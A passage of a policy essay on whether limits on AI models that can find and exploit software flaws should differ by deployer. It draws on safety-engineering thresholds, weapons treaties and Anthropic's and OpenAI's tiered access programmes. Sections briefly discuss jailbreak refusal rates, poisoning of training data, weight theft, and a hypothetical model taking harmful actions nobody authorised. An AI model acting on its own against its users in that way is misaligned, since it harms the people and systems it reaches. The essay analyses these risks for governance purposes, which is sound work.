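How much such a limit would rule out depends on whether it is a red line or a risk threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined both terms for the 166 experts who took part. A red line is a level of ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, while a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe harm may be. If Mythos Preview had crossed a red line that applied to everyone, neither the NSA nor Microsoft could have had it. Under a common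 risk threshold, both could have had it if each kept the risk below that threshold.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces red lines to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Engineers have mostly worked with risk thresholds, and the most developed argument against loosening limits for the military starts from those thresholds.

### What safety engineers require

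*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies have persuaded governments to accept lower safety standards for military AI than for other dangerous technology. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin by asking how safe is safe enough. An engineer can't call a system safe without knowing how much risk people will tolerate, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody has to act. They trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr suggested that nuclear power should expose a person to at most a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept, and he saw it as the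 mark of an autocracy when experts did both. He also thought autocracies and armies put too much weight on the welfare of the regime and too little on what happens to each person.

Britain set its nuclear risk limits in roughly the way Starr wanted. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could respond to them.

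Once there is a threshold, engineers turn it into requirements. One common scale has four Safety Integrity Levels. The lowest allows a protective system to fail between once in 100 and once in ten times it is needed, and the highest allows at most one failure in 10,000. The engineers then write a safety case, which uses evidence to show that a particular system meets its requirement in a particular setting.

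Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of changing what this vocabulary means while still using it, which they call "safety revisionism". Google DeepMind wrote about basing a target on a safety case, but in engineering the target comes first and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Red-teaming in AI usually means prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful, rather than staging an attack on an organisation. Developers test models on general benchmarks, whereas an aviation regulator certifies a specific design for specific conditions.

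Others less hostile to the industry have noticed the same gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. A capability threshold shows that harm is possible but often leaves out who might cause it and how likely they are to try. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, quantifies the damage but not its probability. American aviation rules, by contrast, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that nobody has published an authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risks.

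### Why looser rules might hurt the state that adopts them

AI companies and their allies in government often justify rapid military adoption by pointing to a race with China. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that lower thresholds could keep the United States from gaining the advantage it seeks.

Part of the danger is that officials will approve a bad system because its paperwork uses familiar words. A military official who reads "safety case" may assume that someone has shown the system to be dependable for the job. Critics argue that Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI, added to this danger by testing general capabilities instead of starting from established military practice.

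Commercial models also give an enemy new ways to attack military systems. An attacker could plant bad examples in a commercial model's training data or tamper with other parts of its supply chain, and the military version would inherit the problem because developers don't keep the two separate enough. Errors can then build up as one system feeds another. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who didn't have one. A commander who relied on such an estimate could kill many more people than expected, and might break the law of war without knowing it.

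Finally, they worry that low standards will spread. Military safety standards influence civilian ones, so a threshold relaxed for the battlefield may later be adopted in policing or the power supply.

In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West treated fears about dangerous capabilities as largely speculative and doubted that models could cope with anything unlike their training data. The zero-days that Mythos found the following year undermine their scepticism about what models can do. The complaint about dependability still stands, because a model that is superb at breaking into computers can still break into the wrong one.

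A bigger problem with using the paper to defend a universal limit is that Khlaaf and Myers West don't propose one. They want thresholds for specific applications, and say that nobody can assess an AI system's safety in the abstract. They object to letting the military meet looser safety standards because it is in a hurry. A rule barring every deployer from having a model above a certain level of hacking ability would rely on the kind of general capability measure they dislike.

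### Who bears the risk

Safety engineers also set different limits for different operators. Until November 2024, the design target for British military aircraft was less than one loss or death from technical failure in a million flying hours, ten times looser than the commercial equivalent. The Military Aviation Authority's *Transitional Arrangements for RA 1230* (2024) attributed the difference to different design needs and "the acceptance of higher societal Risk for military operations".

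The current rule, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1230*, sets targets for how often an individual failure that could kill someone or destroy the aircraft may occur. It allows one per billion flying hours for aircraft based on large civil designs, one per 100 million for several classes of military design, and a higher rate for some drones. A military plane based on an airliner has the same target as the airliner, so at least part of the difference comes from the design and not from who is flying it.

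Civilian limits vary too. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the highest tolerable risk of death at about one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. It also says that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war.

These numbers depend largely on who might get hurt, so they count less against a single limit than they seem to. Workers know about the danger and get paid, while people living beside a factory have the risk imposed on them. The military rule counts deaths among what it calls first and second parties, broadly the crew and others involved in the flying. An offensive cyber operation mostly endangers people who never agreed to the risk, such as the staff of a hospital that runs the same software as the target. They resemble the factory's neighbours, so if the reasoning behind HSE's figures carries over, they should get the stricter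 limit even when the operator is a government.

One principle in HSE's framework is that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE normally rules out any activity whose risk is above the upper limit, whatever the benefits. This supports a universal limit better than anything in the military standards, because the limit is based on the right of the person it protects.

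This view still doesn't settle what to do about harm that the deployer intends. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a missile that shoots down an attacking aircraft. Debris may fall on a house, and engineers should make that as unlikely as they reasonably can. But they can't treat the destruction of the aircraft as a risk to minimise, because then the safest missile would be one that never hits anything. Defence standards therefore cover accidents and leave intended effects to military decisions and the law of armed conflict.

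The same division applies to the NSA. If the agency's exploit spreads to computers it never meant to attack, or a thief copies the model's weights, that is an accident, and safety engineering supports holding the agency to the same demanding limit as anyone else. But safety engineering does not address whether the agency should deliberately copy a foreign ministry's files. The law of armed conflict may not help much either, since much spying takes place in peacetime.

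### An exception every state can claim

The argument from precedent does cover intended harm. Suppose the NSA gets Mythos because it defends a country whose rivals are building similar tools. Every state with an intelligence agency can give the same reason for its own agency. If that reason justifies access for the United States, it also does so for China, and an American official who disagrees has to find a further difference between the two countries.

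That difference could be nationality, but other countries have no reason to accept a rule that favours Americans. It could be something more general, such as independent courts or a legislature that supervises intelligence agencies. A rule based on those features would be fairer, but any state that had them would qualify, and states that didn't would claim to have them. The rule might also exclude a poorly supervised American agency.

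The exception is easy to copy because it takes little to set up. A Chinese developer could withhold a model from the public as too dangerous, give it to the Ministry of State Security, and explain both decisions in much the same words as an American company. Governments are already making such arrangements routine. Just Security, an American law and policy site, reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies that cleared the way for using their AI in classified systems.

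The argument is hard to rebut as a point about justification, but it is weaker as a prediction. States were collecting zero-days long before AI models could find them, and China would probably give its agencies its best models whatever Anthropic did. Refusing the NSA would therefore do little by itself to restrain other states. It might matter later if governments tried to negotiate a limit, because a state that had exempted itself would find it harder to ask others not to do the same.

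### What three treaties do

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model for military AI, partly because people in AI already know the basic ideas. But the treaties on biological and chemical weapons are more useful precedents for deciding whether a limit should depend on the deployer.

According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the treaty's members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, forbids germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing specific germs. It also forbids the equipment for using them in war. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but no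 army may grow it as a weapon, and the rule is the same for the United States and Iran.

A rule based on purpose is easy to cheat on if nobody checks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing. Much of it operated under the cover of civilian research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention follows a similar principle but has inspectors. Under the treaty text, reproduced by NTI, toxic chemicals count as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The OPCW, which carries out the treaty, lists industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement among the permitted purposes. A state's police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but the state may not use it as a method of warfare.

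The treaty includes the condition about quantities because governments can lie about their intentions. *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), describes this objective test as protection against abuse of the test of intent. A government can say it wants nerve agent for testing gas masks, but it would struggle to justify fifty tonnes. For the chemicals on its strictest list, the treaty sets a ceiling of one tonne for every state, whether China or Malta.

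The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, sets limits that depend on the deployer. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, and all other members promise never to get any. The treaty would treat France and Brazil differently even if they wanted a warhead for the same purpose, because only France had tested a device before the cutoff. In return for forgoing weapons, the other members got a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have their weapons, and other members regularly complain about it.

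The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly supports the argument from precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced that it was leaving, and all four now have nuclear weapons. But nearly every other state joined and stayed. An unequal rule can evidently last for decades, at least when what it forbids is expensive to make and hard to hide.

### Which model fits the search for software flaws

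One way to tell whether a rule depends on the purpose or the deployer is to keep the activity the same and change who is doing it. Under a purpose-relative rule, whether the activity is allowed doesn't change. If the NSA and a bank may both use Mythos to test their own networks, that permission depends on purpose. If the NSA may also use it to look for ways into Chinese networks but the bank may not, that permission depends on the deployer.

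A rule that depends on the purpose of the deployment avoids the problem of precedent. If other states claimed the same right to test their own networks, hardly anyone would be worse off.

However, it is difficult to tell why someone is using a model to look for software flaws. The search that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD would have produced the same report for a foreign spy agency. Such a search involves nothing like fifty tonnes of nerve agent that would reveal a hostile purpose. Even a working exploit doesn't prove hostile intent, since defenders write exploits to show that a flaw is serious.

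Defenders and attackers differ in what they do after finding a flaw. Defenders report it to the software's maker and run the exploit only on machines whose owners have agreed, while attackers do neither. A purpose-relative rule for models like Mythos would therefore have to leave the search unrestricted and govern what users do with the flaws they find. It might require every user to report flaws within a fixed time and record the owner's consent for each target. The number of unreported flaws an organisation held could then serve as the objective test, much as quantity does for chemicals.

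A single limit for every deployer suits software better than the nuclear model, which relies on a fixed list of approved holders. Nuclear inspectors can count scarce material, but anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them. A fixed list also makes little sense if other developers soon reach the same level of capability.

Applied evenly, though, such a rule would also forbid the NSA's reported work on foreign networks. States have never agreed to stop spying on one another, and no intelligence agency would willingly show an outsider its list of unreported flaws. Governments could instead make intelligence gathering a permitted purpose, but then they would have to permit it for every state. Anyone who would permit it for the NSA but not for its Chinese counterpart wants a rule that depends on the deployer, even if they defend it in terms of purposes.

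### Keeping the tool in defenders' hands

The main objection to a single limit is that it would take the model away from defenders. A red line in April would have denied Mythos to the companies in Project Glasswing as well as to criminals. The flaws Mythos found would have stayed in the software until somebody else found them, perhaps an attacker using a different model.

Supporters of one limit can reasonably reply that every deployer should be held to the same level of risk, with safeguards that differ as needed. Engineers often work this way. Suppose two chemical plants must each keep the risk of killing the person next door below HSE's limit of one in 10,000 a year. Without a protective system, the annual risk is one in 20 at the first plant and one in 500 at the second. The first plant needs a system that cuts the risk by a factor of 500, which requires Safety Integrity Level 2. The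 second needs only a factor of 20, so Level 1 is enough.

Similarly, monitoring a bank's vetted security team might bring the risk as low as blocking dangerous requests from the public does. The NSA would need another mix of safeguards, with less screening of individual users and more protection against foreign spies stealing the model.

This helps the defenders but gives up much of the original view, which demanded that no favoured user get a lighter version of the rule. Now a trusted user can get one if somebody shows that the risk is no higher. The capability that triggers the rule and the risk it allows are still the same for everyone, so in practice this is tiered access with a common standard.

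The deployer's identity also still affects the estimate of risk. Someone has to judge how likely the NSA is to misuse the model or lose it, and a developer that wants the contract has a motive to underestimate that risk. In aviation, such estimates can be checked against long accident records, but no comparable records exist for a spy agency using a new model. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem with marginal risk. If every developer shows only that its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models, the total risk can keep rising without anyone exceeding a limit. A common standard would need a fixed limit to prevent that.

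Whether a single limit still differs from limits that vary by deployer depends mostly on what counts as harm. If the standard excludes intended damage to foreign networks, as defence standards exclude the intended effects of a missile, the NSA could comply while attacking any foreign network it chose. The limit would then apply equally to every deployer only for accidental harm. If the standard counts a foreign victim's losses like anyone else's, the NSA would have to justify much of its offensive work or stop it. Supporters of one limit can therefore let safeguards vary and still object to favoured users, but only if they insist that harm to foreign victims counts.

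## The view that safeguards should vary with the user

Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their strongest hacking models as dangerous no matter who uses them, but apply different safeguards to different users. The argument for this approach starts from the purpose of a capability threshold.

Developers set thresholds to limit harm. A model that can write exploits does no damage until somebody uses it in an attack or it starts one itself, so the expected harm depends on the user and the safeguards as well as on the model's ability. Users differ in how likely they are to attack anyone, and a developer can check some signs of this, such as whether an applicant is a registered company with a security team. Identical safeguards would either allow too much risk from some users or block useful work by others. The developer should apply the same threshold to everyone but choose safeguards for each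 group.

Someone who wants a red line will reject this view outright. For everyone else, its weak point is the claim about checking users, because a developer can verify who someone is but not what they intend. Identity checks work indirectly, since a criminal must either steal or forge an identity or use their real name and expect a police investigation. These obstacles wouldn't trouble a foreign intelligence service much, because it can give its officers genuine passports and register a company for them.

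OpenAI summarised its version of the principle in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026): the "more powerful or permissive the capability", the stronger the vetting, security commitments and monitoring.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a developer can either release a model to the public with strong safeguards or give it to vetted organisations with none. A million members of the public would use it over a year, and 100 of them want to attack somebody. The safeguards stop 95% of those 100, which leaves five.

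The vetted organisations have 15,000 users, as 200 organisations with 75 users each would. One in 50,000 is malicious, so the expected number of attackers is 0.3, and no safeguard stops them. But if somebody steals the unguarded model and passes it around, all 100 attackers get it. If p is the chance of such a theft during the year, the expected number of successful attackers is:

- public release: 100 × 0.05 = 5
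- vetted access: 0.3 + 100 × p

Vetted access is safer only if p, the chance of theft, is below 4.7%. This assumes that every successful attacker does the same damage. If an attacker with the unguarded model could do twice as much damage as one who got past the public safeguards, the limit would fall to 2.2%.

The answer also depends heavily on how good the public safeguards are. If they stopped 99% of attackers, vetted access would be safer only while the chance of theft was below 0.7%. If they stopped 99.9%, vetted access would be riskier even if theft were impossible. It is hard to tell what share of attackers real safeguards stop. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attackers stopped could be lower than the share of requests refused,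 because an attacker can try more than once, or higher, because OpenAI also has classifiers and can restrict accounts.

In this example, 15,000 vetted users would include 1.5 attackers at the public's rate of one in 10,000, and vetting cuts that to 0.3. That is a fivefold reduction, whereas the public safeguards achieve a twentyfold one. An average vetted user is therefore four times as dangerous as an average member of the public using the safeguarded model, and the vetted group is safer only because it is small. If it grew to 250,000 users, it would include five attackers, as many as get through in the public release, before counting any theft.

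The theft term, p, should cover only the extra chance of theft that vetted access creates, because the developer keeps the weights whichever option it chooses and a thief could take them from its servers in either case. That extra chance may be small if customers use the model over the internet and never hold a copy. It would be larger if a customer ran the model on its own computers, because a thief could then steal it from there too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* mentioned that Anthropic was investigating reports of outsiders reaching Mythos through a vendor within weeks of its launch, so the chance is not negligible.

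In practice, developers run both a guarded public version and an unguarded version for vetted users. The expected number of attackers is then 5.3 without theft and 6.25 with a 1% chance of theft. Adding a vetted programme therefore always increases the expected number of attackers, and the developer has to justify it by the good that defenders do with the model. If there is no chance of theft, the defenders' repairs offset this increase once they make every attacker about 6% less effective. At a 1% chance of theft, they have to make attackers 20% less effective.

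### Harm that nobody intended

In the example so far, only people have caused harm. OpenAI plans for severe cyber harm both from malicious people using a model like Astra and from the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Vetting users helps only with malicious use.

Suppose that in one year the model does something seriously harmful on its own initiative for one user in 10,000, whoever the user is, and that each incident does as much harm as one successful attacker. The public release would then lead to 100 such incidents in addition to its five attackers. Vetted access would lead to 1.5 in addition to its 0.3, leaving theft aside. Over 95% of the harm from the public release would then not depend on who the users are.

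Unintended harm exceeds deliberate misuse at a much lower rate of misbehavior than that. The threshold is one user in 200,000 for the public release and one in 50,000 for the vetted group. If the model misbehaved for only one user in ten million, the developer could leave unintended harm out of the calculation.

When the risk from the model itself is large, vetted access still looks much safer, but only because fewer people use the model. A developer could get the same benefit by admitting 15,000 people at random. Training the model to behave better, monitoring what it does, and limiting what it can reach would address the risk directly. Those safeguards should be the same for a bank and a teenager, or stricter for the bank if its security team lets the model run for days with hacking tools. A developer that removes safeguards for a trusted user should therefore keep the ones that protect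 against the model's own misbehavior.

### From structured access to tiers

The idea behind these programmes is older than models that can find zero-days. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, argued that developers should stop treating release as a choice between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Under what Shevlane called structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model, usually over the internet. The developer can then limit what people do with it. Without this arrangement it would be hard to give different users different safeguards, since anyone with the weights can modify the model to remove them.

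Structured access mainly aims to prevent dangerous uses. Differential access, a later strategy for managing AI hacking abilities, also aims to give defenders a lead over attackers. It has three levels, which depend on how dangerous the ability is.

At the lowest level, developers promote access. They may publish the model openly or pay for defenders to use it. At the middle level, they manage access by sorting users into tiers. Makers of operating systems and major security products might get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers could use it to demonstrate a flaw but not to plan a whole attack on a named target, and everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards. At the highest level, for models that could give a poorly funded hacker the abilities of a state, developers deny access by default and make exceptions for a few defenders. In the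 extreme case, only the developer and governments would have the model.

A defender's priority for access depends on how much other people rely on it and how well it can protect that access. A defender that many people rely on may be poorly protected. A water utility, for example, may have one overworked technician and weak passwords, which makes it a poor place to put a hacking model without safeguards. One solution is for a well-protected organisation to run the model, attack the utility's systems with the utility's consent, and give it a report.

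Mythos Preview began at the highest of these levels in April. By October its successors had moved to the middle one.

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing by how much harm an attack on them could cause. In June, it added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 initial partners. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

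Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first relaxed the safeguards only on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals as well as organisations. According to Anthropic's guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows government ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. Organisations also give their business registration and attest to basic security measures, such as replacing the keys that let their software use the model at least every seven days. Members can use the model to analyse malware, respond to break-ins and confirm that a flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

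Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks on an organisation's systems. Applicants must show that attacking systems with permission is their job. A testing firm can show this with recent credit for a published flaw or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. All members must attest to background checks and controls on their staff's devices and network connections.

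The top tier, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, and the applicant has to explain what work it can't do in the tier below. Anthropic said existing Glasswing members would move into this tier.

In the upper tiers, each organisation can have at most 75 people approved for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within that limit. Anthropic doesn't give the programme's total membership in the guide.

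Most members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what the automated monitors flag. Organisations with an existing exemption can use the models without data retention. Anthropic may therefore be least able to examine the past work of some of the users it trusts most.

Government red teams can also apply. They need slightly less paperwork than a company's in-house team, which must also document its employer's security programme. But someone with authority over the target must approve each test in advance. All tiers forbid causing physical damage and destroying data on a large scale. The programme's terms could cover an agency that tests its own government's networks, but not one that breaks into another government's.

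### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and added tiers in April for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products, and has had two tiers since August.

Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work. Daybreak Red is for more dangerous research and offers models that OpenAI trained specially for hacking. OpenAI restricts its models with both classifiers and refusal training. When Blue launched in August, it removed the classifiers but kept the trained refusals.

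In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured the effect using a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version trained for Red, completed 95.0%, so nearly all of the added danger for this kind of work came with Red.

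Individuals can get Blue but usually not Red. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The key protects against account theft, which a criminal may find easier than getting approved. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes business verification followed by internal suitability checks. Red members must also use single sign-on, which lets an employer control all its staff's logins in one place. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval, and by default software can send it requests only from an agreed list of internet addresses.

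OpenAI is stricter about who can loosen the safeguards on its stronger models. In September it planned to let Blue members use Astra for advanced cyber work after a small group of testers, but in late November users with only Blue access still had Astra's standard safeguards and needed Red access to loosen them. OpenAI applies the same rule to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, while Blue members can still use the less capable GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. The safeguards therefore depend on both the model's ability and the user, as they should under the expected-harm argument.

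OpenAI says it monitors use, requires legal attestations from members and limits them to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of members in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence and law enforcement organisations. The company did not say how many had access to Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
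|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, description of work, basic account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Proof of professional testing, background checks, controlled devices | Exploit development and authorised attacks |
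| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Joint review with the US government, authority to test critical systems | Tests of power grids, aircraft software and bank networks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and physical key for individuals, business verification for organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare individual exceptions | Separate approval, single sign-on | Models trained for hacking, fewer refusals on Astra |

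These checks can fail without anyone lying. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Blue from the individual accounts affected and invited their owners to apply again. It did not say how many accounts were affected or whether any had misused the model. Neither company has published the real chance that a vetted user is malicious, which the example above set at one in 50,000, and neither could easily measure it.

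### Companies that choose the defenders

Tiered access lets AI companies influence which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that security firms used to gain an advantage mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also gain one from access to models. In April, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies, while most of their smaller competitors had to use weaker models.

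Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security tools. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws, as do products from companies that need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos. This is a problem even if Anthropic and OpenAI act in good faith, because a security firm that depends on an AI company for its main tool will hesitate to criticise it or compete with it.

The companies have made selection somewhat fairer since April. Anyone can now read what Anthropic wants from a testing firm, and the alternative route for small firms means they don't need a well-known name. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. One is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favour almost anyone, though OpenAI does say that buying its products won't guarantee access.

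Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule or explain a failed identity check. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days but may narrow or withdraw access at its discretion when it detects activity that violates its policies. An outside body that heard appeals would help. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually take over large security projects of this kind, and choosing their members would be a sensible part of that job.

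These complaints are a stronger argument for better rules for choosing users than for identical safeguards for everyone. Without tiers, the companies would have to block exploit work for all defenders or unlock it for all attackers. Somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and the realistic alternatives to the companies are a government or a body that both sides trust.

### Defenders without a security team

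If only large companies have the best models, their software gets safer while the easiest targets stay as vulnerable as before. A criminal who can't get into a large bank may attack a school district instead. OpenAI made this argument against Anthropic's approach in April. Without naming Anthropic, it criticised limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". OpenAI had a commercial reason to say so, but Anthropic agreed about the scale of the need, estimating in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

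Admitting hundreds of thousands of organisations would undo much of the safety that comes from keeping the group of users small. In the invented example, vetted access lost its advantage at 250,000 users, and these organisations would have far more users than that.

Developers can avoid most of this trade-off by giving small defenders the model's results but not the model itself. Anthropic's scan-only access, introduced in August, works this way. A utility that receives only a list of patches can't steer the model towards an attack, so the developer doesn't need to know much about the utility's staff. Under the Cyber Verification Program, a security company can use Claude on a customer's behalf and hand over the finished work if Anthropic approves the service first. OpenAI said its partners offered more than 35 products and services built on its cyber models.

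Both companies have also spent money on the problem. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing in April and another $35 million for open-source security in August. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering free scans to open-source projects and on-site engineers to infrastructure operators. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, which it wants water utilities, local governments, small banks and similar organisations to use within about six months.

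Even so, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders without special access find that models refuse legitimate work. The burden of strict public safeguards falls mostly on people who can't get through an application process.

Access may not be small defenders' greatest need. Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, examined 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported and counted just 217 marked as fixed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded 15 more fixes.

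That is 0.6% of the findings. The true figure is probably higher, because a maintainer can repair a flaw without anyone updating the record, and VulnCheck's count may not include repairs that Glasswing members made to their own products. It is still a poor result for the expected-harm argument, which holds only if defenders gain enough from the unguarded model to outweigh the risk of misuse and theft. Anthropic conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The companies could improve the balance more by paying people to write and test patches than by admitting more people to search for flaws.

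### Defenders in other countries

Countries share much of their software. When an American company fixes a flaw in Linux, a hospital in Kenya benefits once it installs the update. This weakens the complaint that the programmes favour Americans, but shared fixes don't help with software that only one country uses or with badly configured networks.

The programmes have become more international. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI said in April that it would extend its programme to "trusted democratic allies and partners". Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions.

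Foreign access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. On June 12 Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might now need ways to assess their users' nationality. About two weeks later, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). It lifted the restrictions on both models a few days later.

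The expected-harm argument does little to support such a rule. Nationality may help predict the risk that a hostile government will pressure a user, but a German hospital's security team is hardly more likely to attack anyone than an American one. The order also covered Fable, the version with safeguards for the general public. A government that wanted to limit harm would have looked at a foreign organisation's work and security, as the companies do in their own checks. Excluding foreigners makes more sense if the aim is to keep an advantage for one's own country.

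The same tension remains in Anthropic's top tier. A Brazilian team that wanted to use Mythos for its most sensitive tests of Brazil's power grid would have to describe the work in an application. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government, whose own agencies spy on foreign networks.

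## The view that states may use what the public may not

Vetting programmes sort users by how likely they are to attack anyone. An intelligence agency fails that test because breaking into other people's computers is part of its job. People who want the NSA to use a model without safeguards for offensive operations therefore need a different argument, usually that a state may do things its citizens may not. Police may search a house with a warrant and soldiers may fire missiles, but a private citizen may do neither, however skilled.

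This argument is about permission, not safeguards. It has four premises: states have lawful authority to use force and to spy, rivals will get the capability anyway, states answer for how they use it, and some offensive operations prevent greater harm.

### Lawful authority

Both sides of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon accept some version of the first premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A day later Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon as Secretary of War, demanded Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose". Both statements appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed.

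The premise is true, but only within limits. American law can authorise an agency to break into a server in Shanghai, but the server's owner never agreed to that law, and Chinese law treats the break-in as a crime. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, but it bans force between states except in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's approval. A cyber operation that wrecked a power station would probably count as force. The premise therefore supports copying a ministry's files more than cutting off a city's electricity.

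A state's right to act also doesn't include a right to use every tool, as the ban on chemical weapons shows, and it doesn't oblige any particular company to supply the tools.

Restricting a state to lawful uses is a weak limit where the law is out of date. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", in ways lawmakers had not planned for. The same is largely true of hacking. Governments developed their espionage practices when finding a zero-day took a rare expert weeks or months. The shortage of experts limited how many networks an agency could enter, and a model like Mythos loosens that limit.

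Anthropic has made this argument on behalf of Americans but not the owners of foreign networks. A defender of the distinction could say that American law deliberately gives foreigners little protection, while its gaps on AI surveillance of Americans are accidental. That explains the law but gives foreigners no reason to accept it.

### Rivals and replacements

The former official who called an end to the NSA's work "unilateral disarmament" was relying on the second premise. The factual half of that premise is strong. Anthropic itself expected competitors to catch up, and OpenAI released Astra five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Neither fact shows how far China's agencies have got, but it would be rash to assume they will never catch up.

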